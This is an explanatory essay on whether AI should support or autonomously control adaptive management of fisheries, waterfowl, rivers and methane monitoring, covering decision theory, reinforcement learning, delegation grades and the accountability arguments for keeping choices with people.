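# AI in Adaptive Climate and Resource Management: Decision Support or Autonomous Control

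## How adaptive management works and what can be handed to a machine

Adaptive management is a method for running fisheries, rivers, forests, wildlife populations and other natural systems that nobody fully understands. An agency repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as how many fish the boats may land this year or how much water a dam should release this month, and monitors the results. It plans these decisions so that the results reduce the uncertainty that matters for later ones. Ecologists at the University of British Columbia and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) developed the approach in the 1970s and 1980s.

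Artificial intelligence can play two roles in adaptive management. In decision support, AI observes, predicts, compares or recommends, and a person or institution chooses the action. In autonomous control, AI chooses actions and carries them out without needing approval for each one. Researchers and managers disagree about which role AI should have, and some critics argue that both roles give whoever builds the software more influence over political choices. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of a decision a machine takes over, and the two labels don't distinguish all of those parts.

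### Learning by managing

Adaptive management began as a criticism of environmental impact assessment, in which experts list the harms a project might do after its designers have settled the main features. Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, objected that nobody can foresee most of a project's effects, and that a survey of an ecosystem's current behavior seldom reveals how it would behave under changed conditions. They wanted managers to be able to learn by trial and error, which they said works only if someone survives the error to learn from it, the trial does not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter is willing to start again. Large investments of money and prestige make that willingness unlikely. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979) describes how insecticide spraying in New Brunswick saved the forest industry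 from the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifer needles, but left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks. When people began to worry about their health and oppose the spraying, the remaining options were few and costly.

Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, turned the complaint into a theory of learning. He opens with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Managers had records from 1939 to 1973 of how many adults spawned and how many offspring returned four years later. Within the range of those records, offspring increased roughly in proportion to spawners. There were no data beyond that range, and Walters drew two curves that fitted the existing points equally well. In one, offspring peak and then decline as spawners increase. In the other, offspring keep rising before levelling off, so letting more fish spawn would raise later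 catches. Letting more fish spawn would also show which curve was right, which reanalysing the old records could not do, but fishermen would lose catch in the meantime. Some biologists preferred to leave harvests unchanged and do more basic research. Walters replied that factors such as disease appear only at the scale of the whole population, so small experiments would leave the question open and delay any chance of larger catches.

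The salmon case includes every step of the adaptive management cycle. Managers write down competing models of how the system responds, choose an action, monitor the results, compare them with each model's predictions, and revise their confidence in the models before choosing again. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, the US Interior Department's guide to the method, contrast this with ad hoc trial and error, in which a manager whose first choice disappoints has no systematic way to learn from that result when making the second.

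Plenty of programmes carry the name without the cycle. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe the familiar restoration programme that never writes down an alternative hypothesis, underfunds its monitoring and has no rule for what will change if the results differ from expectations. Years later it has data but no learning. They would have agencies screen each problem before calling it adaptive management, and four conditions carry most of the weight:

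- The decision must recur. Setting the height of a sea wall is close to a one-off, whereas deciding when to close a flood gate comes round with every storm.
- The uncertainty must be reducible, and it must bear on which action is best. Year-to-year variation in the weather does not shrink with study. At the other extreme, if nobody can even list the possibilities, there are no rival models to compare.
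- The manager needs enough control for actions to have a visible effect, which is often missing where several authorities pursue their own agendas.
- Later decisions must be free to differ from earlier ones. An agency bound by law or contract to a fixed course can learn that the course is wrong and still be unable to leave it.

Johnson and Pine add that the agency must have legal authority over the problem, and that stakeholders must be able to agree on numerical objectives, meaning the quantity or weighted set of quantities that management is meant to maximise. If the answer to any of the screening questions is no, they see reason to consider another way of making the decision. This test excludes a good deal of climate policy.

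### The decision as a formal problem

Adaptive managers and computer scientists write down a recurrent decision in much the same way. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, set it out as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends on the present condition of the system and the action taken, and on nothing earlier. It has five parts:

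- The state, *s*, is the condition of the system at the moment of decision, such as the number of adult salmon or the level of a reservoir.
- The action, *a*, is what the manager can do, such as set a quota or open a gate.
- The transition, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), is the probability that the system will be in state *s′* at the next decision, given state *s* and action *a* now.
- The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is a number for how good the immediate result is. This is where the objective enters.
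- The decision rule, π, assigns an action to every state. Computer scientists call it a "policy", a word with a different meaning in government.

The task is to find the rule π that makes the expected total of present and future rewards as large as possible:

E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The subscripts count decisions from the present one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With yearly decisions and γ at 0.95, a tonne of fish caught ten years from now counts for about 60 per cent as much as a tonne caught today.

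Trying out every possible rule would take forever. The mathematician Richard Bellman found a shortcut, dynamic programming, which rests on the observation that the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*) ]

The sum Σ runs over all possible next states. A computer works backwards from an arbitrary end date to find the best action for every possible state. This becomes difficult as the number of states grows. Walters points out that six state variables with ten levels each already make a million combinations, each needing its own small optimisation at every step. Programmes have coped by simplifying their models. Chapman and colleagues describe the formal model used on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, where managers spent years adjusting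 flows below a hydropower dam. It had three states and four possible flow regimes, although the river has many species, recreational users, seasonal changes in temperature and a dam that earns revenue.

### Updating belief, passively or actively

The equations so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. In adaptive management they are uncertain, and each competing model has its own set. Managers therefore give each model a weight, the probability that it is the right one, and update the weights using Bayes' rule. They multiply each model's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that model (its likelihood), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

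Suppose two models of a fish population each start with a weight of 0.5. The observed survey count has a likelihood of 0.3 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which sum to 0.20. Dividing each product by that sum gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second year with the same likelihoods would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

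Whether the shift in weights matters depends on the choices available. Suppose a large quota is worth 10 if the first model is right and nothing if the second is, while a small quota is worth 6 either way. At even weights, the large quota has an expected value of 5, so the small quota is better. When the first model's weight rises to 0.75, the large quota's expected value rises to 7.5, and it becomes the better choice. If the small quota had been better under both models, the survey would have improved the agency's knowledge of the fish without changing its decision.

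Johnson and Pine argue that Bayesian updating suits repeated decisions because each year's weights become the starting point for the next. U.S. federal regulators of duck hunting reweight their population models this way every year, as Williams and Brown (2018) describe in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* continues these annual updates. However, the update uses only the ratio of the likelihoods, so the weights can't show whether all the models predicted badly. Had the likelihoods been 0.003 and 0.001, the weights would again have been 0.75 and 0.25, although both models had predicted the count badly.

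Equal likelihoods would have left the weights where they were, and here the manager's own action comes in. On the Fraser, the two curves agree about the spawning numbers that managers had historically allowed. A manager who lets the same number of salmon spawn every year will never find out which curve is right, however carefully the agency counts. Walters accordingly separates two kinds of learning. A passively adaptive manager takes the action that looks best on current estimates, updates the estimates when results come in, and repeats. An actively adaptive manager also chooses some actions for what they will reveal. In the formal version the weights *w* become part of the state:

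V(*s*, *w*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P*w*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*, *w′*) ]

P*w* is the average of the models' predictions under the current weights, and *w′* is the weights after the manager has seen *s′*. When the models disagree about what an action will do, the calculation now includes the value of the better decisions that action makes possible later, and compares it with the catch given up.

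The line between passive learning and deliberate experiment is less sharp in practice. Walters recalls a British Columbia sockeye stock for which a routine analysis, not designed as an experiment, recommended several times the current number of spawners. After heated debate, managers agreed to rebuild the runs, partly as an "experiment in rehabilitation". Passive learning can thus produce informative variation as a by-product. In simulations that Walters reviews, passive rules did well on stocks that were unexploited at the outset but often failed on those already overfished when records began, because the rules treated the depressed numbers as normal and kept them there. The only reliable remedy was to stop fishing for ten to twenty years.

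### Reinforcement learning and a changing world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program finds a decision rule by trying actions, usually in simulation. The program starts with an untrained rule and adjusts it so that actions that earn higher rewards become more likely. Chapman and colleagues describe training runs of hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes. The states, actions and rewards are those of the Markov decision process. Bayesian updating gives an agency a better idea of how the fish population works, whereas the "model-free" methods that interest Chapman and colleagues learn the decision rule directly, without trying to establish which model is true. They can therefore handle many more variables than dynamic programming can.

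The name "model-free" is slightly misleading when training takes place in a simulator, because the simulator is built on assumptions about the real system. A rule trained in a single simulated environment often fails after small changes, and may depend on details as trivial as the units of measurement. Developers therefore train across many varied simulations. They can also train on historical records, but these contain only the actions managers took and give little information about the alternatives.

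Chapman and colleagues compare the training stage, when the program explores, to active adaptive management, and the later stage, when it applies what it has learned, to passive adaptive management. The comparison is loose, because a passively adaptive manager still revises estimates after every season, whereas a trained rule in ordinary use stays fixed unless someone arranges for it to keep learning. Letting a machine apply a fixed rule is therefore a separate decision from letting it change the rule.

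The difference matters most under non-stationarity, when the rules by which a system responds change over time. A managed population goes up and down even when those rules are fixed. Under non-stationarity, the transition probabilities themselves change, so that the same number of spawners in a warmer river yields fewer offspring than it used to. The Interior Department guide by Williams and Brown says managers will increasingly have to build directional change of this kind, such as climate change, into their strategies. One remedy is to give old data less weight. In Walters's exercise on a fenced deer herd, multiplying the weight by 0.8 for each year back in time amounts to using about five years of data, and multiplying by 0.95 amounts to using about twenty. The lower factor detects change sooner but makes the estimates less stable, and no factor avoids both slow detection and unstable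 estimates. Steady management can make change even harder to detect, because harvests that keep the herd at a constant size leave little variation from which to see that its habitat has deteriorated.

### Three loops of learning

Everything described so far relies on objectives, permitted actions and models that somebody else has set. Johnson and Pine distinguish three loops of learning by how much of this framework is open to revision. In single-loop learning, managers adjust their actions in response to results, as with the quota above. In double-loop learning, they re-examine the goals and assumptions. In triple-loop learning, they ask whether the institution making the decisions is still fit to make them, which may mean moving authority or merging programmes. (Some writers use "triple-loop learning" to mean rethinking underlying values and beliefs.) Johnson and Pine judge that most programmes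 achieve single-loop learning at best.

Florida's alligator management shows how objectives can change. Managers originally aimed to avoid a decline in the population. As the population grew, so did complaints about nuisance alligators, and Williams and Brown report that the objective became to keep numbers within 25 per cent of their 1980s level. Updating the population models would not have produced that change, because the problem was not in the models. The outer loops also need to run more slowly, because an agency that revises its objectives as often as its actions cannot tell which revision caused which result.

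Data can also play a part in the second loop. Williams and Brown describe a procedure that collects several candidate objectives from stakeholders, combines them with weights, and adjusts the weights as monitoring results arrive, much as model weights are adjusted. A computer could run this procedure. Monitoring can show that an objective is unattainable or undermines another. It is much harder to see how a count of alligators could establish how many alligators people should tolerate, and a formula that adjusts the weights has to include an answer to that question.

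### Six steps and four grades of delegation

Walters compared a computed decision rule, which he called a black box, with a competent manager working by intuition. The manager plots past catches and abundance, forms a rough idea of how the stock responds, smooths out measurement errors by eye, projects what various harvests would do, and picks the one with the best balance of present catch and future stock. He concluded that the black box takes the same steps, but precisely and repeatably, so analysts can test it in simulation and improve it. His comparison suggests dividing a decision into observing the system, predicting how it will respond, proposing actions, choosing one, acting, and from time to time revising the aim. A machine can take on any of these steps, with more or less authority.

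| Grade of delegation | What the machine does | What people do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies counts, forecasts or options | Choose and carry out the action | The old setting stays |
| Approval of each action | Prepares a specific action | Accept or reject it before it takes effect | The old setting stays |
| Action subject to veto | Starts the action | Watch, and intervene if they object | The action goes ahead |
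| Action within limits | Chooses and acts inside bounds set in advance | Set the bounds and take over outside them | The machine carries on until it reaches a bound |

The second grade puts a human in the loop, and the third puts a human on the loop. If an overworked official ignores the screen, no action goes ahead under the second grade, but every action does under the third. Chapman and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, for systems that pass a decision to human experts when the program's uncertainty is high, so the program determines when the experts are consulted. The bounds in the fourth grade are operating limits, and the controller must stop or hand over control outside them.

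The grades apply to the early steps as much as to the late ones. Software that counts fish on video can send its totals to a biologist who approves each one, or it can feed them straight into the stock estimate unless a total falls outside a plausible range. Forecasts can be handled either way too. Even a program that only proposes options needs an objective to rank them. Johnson and Pine advise scientists against recommending actions because any recommendation will reflect the scientist's own values, and a computer's ranking likewise reflects the weights in its reward function. Choosing and acting can also be delegated separately. A fishery that has agreed on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns stock estimates into a catch limit, has delegated the choice in advance without AI, while inspectors and skippers still carry it out.

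Decision support and autonomous control are therefore the ends of a scale, and a single programme can sit at several points on it. At a hypothetical river authority with one large dam, sensors log the water level and software forecasts inflow, without anyone checking either from hour to hour. A controller moves the gates by itself as long as the flow downstream stays between a minimum for fish and a maximum for the towns. For a flood release, it prepares a schedule that the duty engineer must approve. Once a year, a program suggests a revised seasonal plan, which managers can accept or reject. The board decides how much hydropower revenue to give up for the fish, after public hearings and with no machine involved. "Autonomous" and "human-led" would each describe only some of this programme's decisions. The authority could also move one decision along the scale without changing the others,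 for instance by letting the controller make flood releases unless the engineer vetoes them.

Walters saw early on why someone might want a machine to choose the action. Passive adaptation works in theory only if managers do what the updated estimates imply, and he had sat in meetings where they did not. When new data produced estimates far from the old ones, people looked for an arithmetic error. If they found none, they set aside the new estimates, or the whole model, and planned from older information. A mechanical controller would have acted on the new estimates. Walters did not think managers should follow them blindly, and wrote that they would be fools not to question new data and old models. But he also thought such questioning easily becomes an excuse for inaction when bold changes are needed.

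## The case for AI as infrastructure for human institutions

The managers whom Walters watched setting aside new estimates had the information they needed and found reasons not to use it. One view of AI in adaptive management begins with that kind of failure. Its supporters want AI to strengthen the parts of learning that agencies neglect, and want people who must answer for the results to go on choosing the actions. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it runs as follows:

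1. Adaptive programmes fail mostly because institutions do not learn, and less often because the science is too weak.
2. Learning requires monitoring, explicit hypotheses, a memory of past decisions, and a choice for which somebody is accountable.
3. AI can make the monitoring, the hypotheses and the memory cheaper.
4. The choice must stay with a body that can justify it and revise it.

Agencies should therefore build AI into the shared systems with which they observe and analyse, and keep the decisions themselves.

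### Why agencies do not learn

Johnson and Pine regard the problems usually blamed for failed programmes (thin monitoring, poor models and too little consultation) as symptoms of how agencies work and what they reward. Walters had reached a similar conclusion in papers from 1997 and 2007, arguing that modelling tools were available but institutions avoided experimental policies, underfunded monitoring and lacked leaders who would carry a difficult programme through.

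An official who publishes two rival hypotheses admits that the agency may be wrong and gives critics a document to quote if the results disappoint. Changing course implies that the earlier decision was a mistake. An official who follows procedure runs neither risk. Over time, an agency that promotes people more consistently for compliance than for candour ends up with leaders poorly suited to learning. Avoiding uncertainty is a rational response to these officials' position, and Johnson and Pine stress that it does not require ignorance or bad faith.

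Johnson and Pine use the example of the Grand Canyon, where falling water levels in Lake Powell make it easier for smallmouth bass and other non-native fish to pass through Glen Canyon Dam into the river below. Nobody knows how well the bass will breed there, how heavily they will prey on other fish, or which controls will work. Institutions under pressure to act quickly may ask scientists for one authoritative forecast, which also shifts the risk of being wrong onto the scientists. Johnson and Pine propose that managers instead test rival hypotheses and state beforehand how their actions will change as evidence comes in.

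They also want agencies to create a dedicated post for a decision analyst, who translates between scientists, stakeholders and decision makers, keeps the models relevant to the decision, and has no policy of their own to promote. Without one, researchers who want their work to influence management tend to take on the role, and they often end up practicing what Johnson and Pine call "stealth advocacy", presenting a preference as analysis. Software that selects the options could also make a preference look like analysis.

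Another proposal is a living decision record, which staff update in every management cycle. It lists the objectives, models, monitoring methods, actions and outcomes, and gives the reasons for any change. Without it, an agency loses knowledge of its past decisions whenever experienced people leave.

Johnson and Pine base this diagnosis on long experience and present no data of their own. They do not count failed programmes or estimate how many failed for institutional reasons, so the word "mostly" in the first premise rests on their judgement and Walters's. The two kinds of cause also overlap. An agency may underfund monitoring because nobody there gains from the results, and cheaper monitoring would then ease the shortage without removing its cause. On the Missouri River, independent scientific review built enough trust to advance recommendations for adaptive management, yet some stakeholders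 still went outside the formal process to limit what the recovery programme could do.

### Thirty years of duck seasons

Johnson and Pine's main example of an agency that does learn is the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. Since 1995, it has used adaptive harvest management to set the limits within which each state chooses its duck-hunting season. The agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) lists four components: a few regulatory options, a set of population models, a weight for each model, and an objective. The options are now a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season, and each of the three open seasons has its own length and daily bag limit.

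The yearly cycle starts with surveys of breeding birds from April to June. Biologists publish the counts in August and apply them to the agreed decision framework in September. The Flyway Councils, which represent the state wildlife agencies along each of the four main migration routes, also meet in September, and a federal committee meets in October. States then choose their seasons within the federal limits. The process takes more than a year, so the counts in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) will inform the 2027–28 season.

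A computer works out beforehand which regulation would yield the largest total harvest over the long run for each combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights. In 2024 the surveys found 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent and 5.16 million ponds, and the liberal regulation was the best choice for the 2025 season. After each new survey, the Service updates the model weights.

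The updating has partly settled an old argument among hunters and biologists over whether shooting is additive, meaning that each duck shot leaves one fewer in spring, or compensatory, meaning that fewer ducks then die of other causes. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) describes how the weights moved towards the additive hypothesis and made harvest policy more conservative than in the programme's early years. The agency got this far without running deliberate experiments. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that passive learning should perform nearly as well as the best active approach, given the models, objectives and regulations then in use. For mid-continent mallards, the Service has since replaced its competing models with one integrated model,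 and it re-estimates the link between hunting and survival every year.

Learning about the objective has gone more slowly. The programme originally aimed to maximise the sustainable harvest, but Johnson and Pine report that managers came to see this as a poor stand-in for what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying the hunt. Johnson and Williams had already warned in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (1999) that managers had probably overestimated how much "achievement-oriented factors" should count in setting regulations. They named unresolved value judgements, and the lack of a good way to debate them, as the greatest threat to the programme. Yet the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's report for the 2025 season still gives maximum long-term harvest as the basic objective for mid-continent and western mallards.

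Managers have changed the aim mainly by adding constraints. In 2003 the Flyway Councils asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaskan birds in that population and had to rescale the threshold. Simulations showed that its first figure, 5.25 million, would make closed seasons 70 per cent more frequent in the two central flyways, and the Service chose 4.75 million instead. People made that decision, using the simulations to compare the effects of each threshold. A newer strategy for pintails, another duck species, goes further and includes hunting participation and a light regulatory burden among its aims. The Service is trying out a three-bird daily limit under this strategy, with a formal review to follow.

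The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service follows the computed answer very closely. Its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) reports that neither the Service nor the councils have recommended any departure from the general duck frameworks since 1995. In 2002 and 2003, after record low numbers and a poor breeding forecast, the Service did impose tighter limits than the pintail framework prescribed, and it then revised the framework in 2004. People in this programme therefore use their judgement mostly to write and amend the rule, and only occasionally to override it.

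The 2026 regulation makes that division more explicit. Until now, officials had to publish at least four rulemaking documents a year, and over the preceding eight years the last one appeared on average seven days before hunting began. A memorandum every three years will replace these documents. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service will still decide harvest levels annually and will issue a new memorandum early if the frameworks call for a change. In a biological emergency, it may set stricter limits than a framework prescribes if it explains why, but looser limits require a new rulemaking to change the framework.

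Climate change strains this arrangement because the harvest rule controls only hunting. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that mallard numbers fell steeply while the total duck count barely changed. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, biologists attribute declining numbers to drought, poor wetlands and long-term habitat loss, and say that prairie water affects yearly changes far more than current harvests do. They expect another liberal season in 2027–28. If they are right about the causes, refining the harvest rule can do little for the ducks.

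*Learning and adaptation in waterfowl conservation* (Johnson, Case and Humburg, 2016) explains that the 2012 revision of the continental waterfowl plan aimed to help waterfowl conservation as a whole cope with accelerating changes in climate and land use. The revision called for integrating harvest and habitat management, which different authorities run. Johnson and Pine find that working groups have met and new bodies have formed, but nobody has restructured the institutions. After the pandemic and budget troubles, the programme's own working group worries that its procedures have become less resilient and less able to respond to large, directional change. When the pandemic stopped the surveys in 2020 and 2021, models could supply the missing population figures because they drew on decades of earlier counts.

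### What AI could make cheaper

The duck programme has achieved its results with surveys, Bayesian statistics and optimisation, without recent advances in AI. Few agencies can afford anything like it. The hope is that AI will let programmes with less money and shorter records learn in the same way.

Monitoring offers the best evidence. *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, recognises species by sound, infers foraging from the movements of tagged animals and maps changes in land use from satellites. Such systems increasingly produce alerts and priority lists as well as records for later study. They have been adopted quickly and with few checks, and Ammar and colleagues want shared standards before the outputs guide high-stakes decisions.

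Their model of good practice is the British Bat Survey. Volunteers put out acoustic sensors, and a program called BatDetect2 identifies species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The survey sets the program's thresholds to miss few calls, which produces more false alarms, and experts then filter the results. Ecologists check uncertain identifications, especially of rare or similar species, and the verified calls help train later versions of the program. The Bat Conservation Trust processes and publishes the data, and turns them into population trends for national biodiversity indicators and conservation status assessments. The survey does not use detections for law enforcement.

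The survey's designers also limit what they collect. They start from a defined question and calculate how much sampling it requires. They keep only selected audio and filter out the frequencies of human speech. Ammar and colleagues argue persuasively that a charity and its volunteers can run AI monitoring openly and with expert review. However, they do not report error rates for the survey or show that it improved a conservation decision, and one of them works for the Trust.

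Methane monitoring provides firmer figures on how much labour AI saves. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Methane Alert and Response System uses AI to search images from more than 30 satellite instruments for large leaks. According to *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a release from the UN information centre UNRIC, the software lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. AI-assisted work picked out 80 to 85 per cent of the detections that experts later confirmed.

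The case that AI makes hypotheses easier to generate is weaker. Language models can search and summarise research, and in early controlled trials they retrieved information about as well as experts did. But Ammar and colleagues consider off-the-shelf use unreliable, and cite evidence linking AI adoption to a narrower range of scientific questions, with more attention to topics that already have plenty of data. That tendency would hurt an adaptive programme, because the hypothesis that matters may concern conditions for which nobody has data, as it did with spawning numbers on the Fraser River.

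Memory is the least explored of the three. Johnson and Pine do not discuss AI, but a language model could plausibly draft their decision record from minutes and data files, and find the reasons for an old decision when a new manager asks. It could also produce a convincing reason that nobody had at the time, so the people who made the decision would have to check the draft while they still remembered their reasons.

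### From tool to infrastructure

AI becomes infrastructure when several organisations share it, someone is responsible for maintaining it, outsiders can audit it, its funding outlasts any one project, and many kinds of users can access the results. River gauges and the long-running duck surveys are infrastructure in this sense. A classifier that one biologist trains for one project is a tool. It usually stops working when the grant ends or the biologist moves on, and the agency can then no longer extend the series of counts.

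If a new version of a bat classifier recognises faint calls that the old one missed, the index will rise even if the number of bats has not changed. Someone must record which version produced each figure and, where possible, rerun old recordings through the new version. Ammar and colleagues ask for documentation of versions, training data and settings. For devices that process recordings in the field, they also want a record of what the device discarded, because auditors cannot examine that data later.

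Steady funding and public access matter as much as documentation. Johnson and Pine argue that learning needs more than occasional grants to change management, and that trust grows when people outside the agency can see the models, the data and the reasons for decisions. A fishing association that can run the stock model itself may still object to a quota, but it can say which assumption it rejects. UNEP has published key methane datasets and code for similar reasons. A company's closed forecasting service could give an agency equally accurate predictions, but outsiders could not examine the models, data or reasoning behind them.

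Shared systems also spread errors. If ten agencies use the same classifier instead of each building their own, a fault in it affects all ten sets of counts rather than one, and agreement between agencies no longer shows that the figures are right. A shared system therefore needs independent checks in each place that uses it. Ammar and colleagues recommend retesting models in every new setting and reporting performance separately by species, habitat and region.

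### Why the choice should stay with people

The fourth premise needs its own defence, because an agency that trusts a machine to count and predict might reasonably let it decide. Billi and Labraña, in *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* (2025), approach the question through the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw organisations as systems that exist by producing decisions. Experts help such organisations to cope with complexity, and Billi and Labraña divide that help into three functions:

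| Function of expertise | What AI can take over | What Billi and Labraña think it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: establishing what the problem is and which facts matter | Finding patterns in more data than people can read | Judging relevance in an unfamiliar setting and connecting different fields |
| Temporal: fitting today's decision to long-term aims as conditions change | Very fast decisions that use large amounts of new information | Anticipating conditions unlike the past and explaining decisions when surprises come |
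| Social: giving certain people a recognised right to decide | Offering justifications and answering some challenges | Holding authority, taking responsibility and reconciling groups that disagree |

One argument for combining AI with human direction is that changing an energy system takes economic, technical, ecological, legal and political knowledge at several scales, and no single expert has all of it. AI can widen what a team can consider, while a person directs the search and questions the AI's suggestions.

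The argument is conceptual, and progress in AI affects some parts of it more than others. The factual and temporal limits are claims about what AI can do, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. An agency that kept people in charge only because software handled new situations badly would have to reconsider with each new model. The social limit does not depend on capability, because a controller would not become accountable to anyone by becoming more accurate. Professional bodies and employers can hold an engineer responsible for a flood release, and the public can demand an explanation from the board that employs the engineer.

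UNEP gives a different reason for keeping people involved. Its 2026 report on its methane work, quoted at length in Jamaica Gleaner's *'Human in the loop'* (2026), states that "human supervision remains indispensable". Its models produce statistical inferences and lack the context to interpret a particular site, so at least two analysts independently review every detection that the AI flags. Leaks that analysts find without a flag go back into the training data. This argument for human review rests on accuracy, so it could weaken as the models improve. It also concerns observation, since UNEP's analysts decide whether a leak is real, while governments and companies decide whether to repair it.

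Legitimacy is therefore the stronger ground for the fourth premise, but it supports less than some of the premise's defenders might want. Duck hunters follow a season that a computer in effect selects, using a rule that state and federal officials negotiated and published, and can amend. Those officials are accountable for the choice of rule. A body can justify and revise a decision rule without approving each action taken under it, so the premise does not by itself rule out autonomous control within limits that such a body has set, but it does rule out a controller whose objective nobody has the authority or the knowledge to change.

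### If information was never the bottleneck

The first premise is a problem for the third, because if agencies ignore the information they already have, making information easier to get may change nothing. The methane system is close to a direct test of this, since AI removed much of the work of finding leaks and left the response to governments and companies. By June 2026, UNEP (2026) had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries. Only 13 per cent received a response, meaning that somebody investigated and sent information back. UNEP had verified just over 40 cases in which emissions fell. Several alerts can concern the same leak, so these figures do not give a repair rate, but action clearly lags far behind detection.

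A defender can point out that response rates vary between countries. Ten countries responded to at least 80 per cent of their alerts. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak, with a near-term benefit that UNEP compares to taking half a million cars off the road each year. Information can be necessary even if it isn't sufficient, because the countries that act still need to know where the leaks are, while the others may need trained staff, money or pressure before they can make use of an alert. UNEP now plans to help countries build the capacity to interpret and respond to alerts, and to work directly with national oil companies.

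The duck programme suggests a further reply, that better information is more likely to change what an agency does if the agency has said in advance how it will use that information. The Service feeds each new duck count into a rule it agreed to before anyone saw the figure, whereas the recipient of a methane alert is only encouraged to investigate. If that is right, the infrastructure has to include the decision rule and a named person who must respond, and software alone would be a poor investment.

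Some supporters also expect publicity to change the incentives. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said that with leaks visible from space, "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice." Exposure can work that way, but officials fear it, according to Johnson and Pine, and may respond by controlling information more tightly, particularly if data is published without their agency's involvement. Johnson and Pine think officials accept openness more readily when agencies and stakeholders design the monitoring together and share ownership of the results.

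When analysis is quick and easy, managers might also keep analysing instead of deciding. Johnson and Pine observe that programmes often stall between planning and action, and they list endless model refinement among the dangers. A manager who can get another simulation by the afternoon has an easy way to postpone an unpopular closure. A manager who does act may simply adopt the software's top-ranked option. Ammar and colleagues call this risk cognitive offloading, and fear that fast models will displace expert judgement because they are convenient, whether or not they are better.

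Deadlines are one protection against delaying decisions for more analysis. The earliest migratory bird seasons have a target opening date of 1 September, and hunting cannot legally begin until the Service has authorised it. Before commissioning a study, an agency can also ask which results would change what it does, and postpone the study if none would. The decision analyst is responsible for asking this, and the role becomes more important as computing gets cheaper, because cost no longer limits how many studies people request.

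Neither protection helps when an agency has the wrong objective. Williams and Brown (2018) argue that learning about the elements of a decision, including its objectives, is at least as important as learning about the resource. The Service became very good at calculating the largest sustainable harvest, but its managers came to doubt that hunters wanted this, and faster calculation would not have resolved the doubt. Supporters can answer that automating routine work would give staff more time to talk to hunters and reconsider the objectives, though a budget office could cut their jobs instead.

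## The case for giving AI more authority to act

An agency that has published a decision rule, and can amend it, does not have to approve every action under that rule and could let a machine act instead. People give five reasons for doing this. Some systems change faster than anyone can approve a response. Some have too many variables for human rules of thumb or classical optimisation. A fixed rule that runs automatically may withstand short-term political pressure. Machines can work in places that would otherwise go unmanaged. Finally, some people want fewer humans in wild places, including managers.

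Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and each supports a different amount of autonomy for different decisions. People can easily lose track of which reason they are relying on, because authority can shift to AI in small steps. *Conservation by algorithm* points out that decision-support tools are by definition only supposed to support human decisions, yet automation is growing.

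### Speed

The argument from speed has three premises: the managed system can pass a harmful threshold before a person could approve a response, an AI controller would respond well enough that acting promptly would do less harm than waiting, and nobody could have decided on the response beforehand.

Suppose a basin stores storm water to keep it out of the streets. Water is entering at 5 cubic metres per second when the control software proposes opening a gate to the river. The duty engineer has to approve this and takes 20 minutes. In that time the basin takes in

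5 m³/s × 1,200 s = 6,000 m³

A basin with 9,000 cubic metres of free space and a net inflow of 300 cubic metres a minute overflows after 30 minutes, so a 20-minute wait for approval uses two-thirds of the time available. With 5,000 cubic metres of free space, it overflows after about 17 minutes, before the approval arrives. The time available is the free space divided by the net inflow, and asking for approval makes sense only when the answer takes much less time than that.

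An agency that spends the same 20 minutes approving next year's catch limit loses nothing, because no boat will fish under the limit until the season opens. The duck regulators take more than a year to get from a count to a hunting season. That delay is a drawback, since ducks breed and die in the meantime, but it comes from surveys, meetings and rulemaking, and removing the final human approval would hardly shorten it. Some decisions fall in between. If boats begin catching a protected species in mid-season, a closure within a day may be soon enough, and the agency could keep human approval by putting someone on call.

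Where the argument does apply, it supports letting the AI act within limits. The water authority's board sets a maximum release and a range of water levels, and the controller moves the gates within those limits. Letting the controller act first and giving an engineer a veto would also remove the delay, but a late veto is less useful in a faster system, so the limits matter more. If opening a gate was a mistake and the engineer needs 20 minutes to notice, a gate releasing 5 cubic metres per second will already have sent 6,000 cubic metres towards the town.

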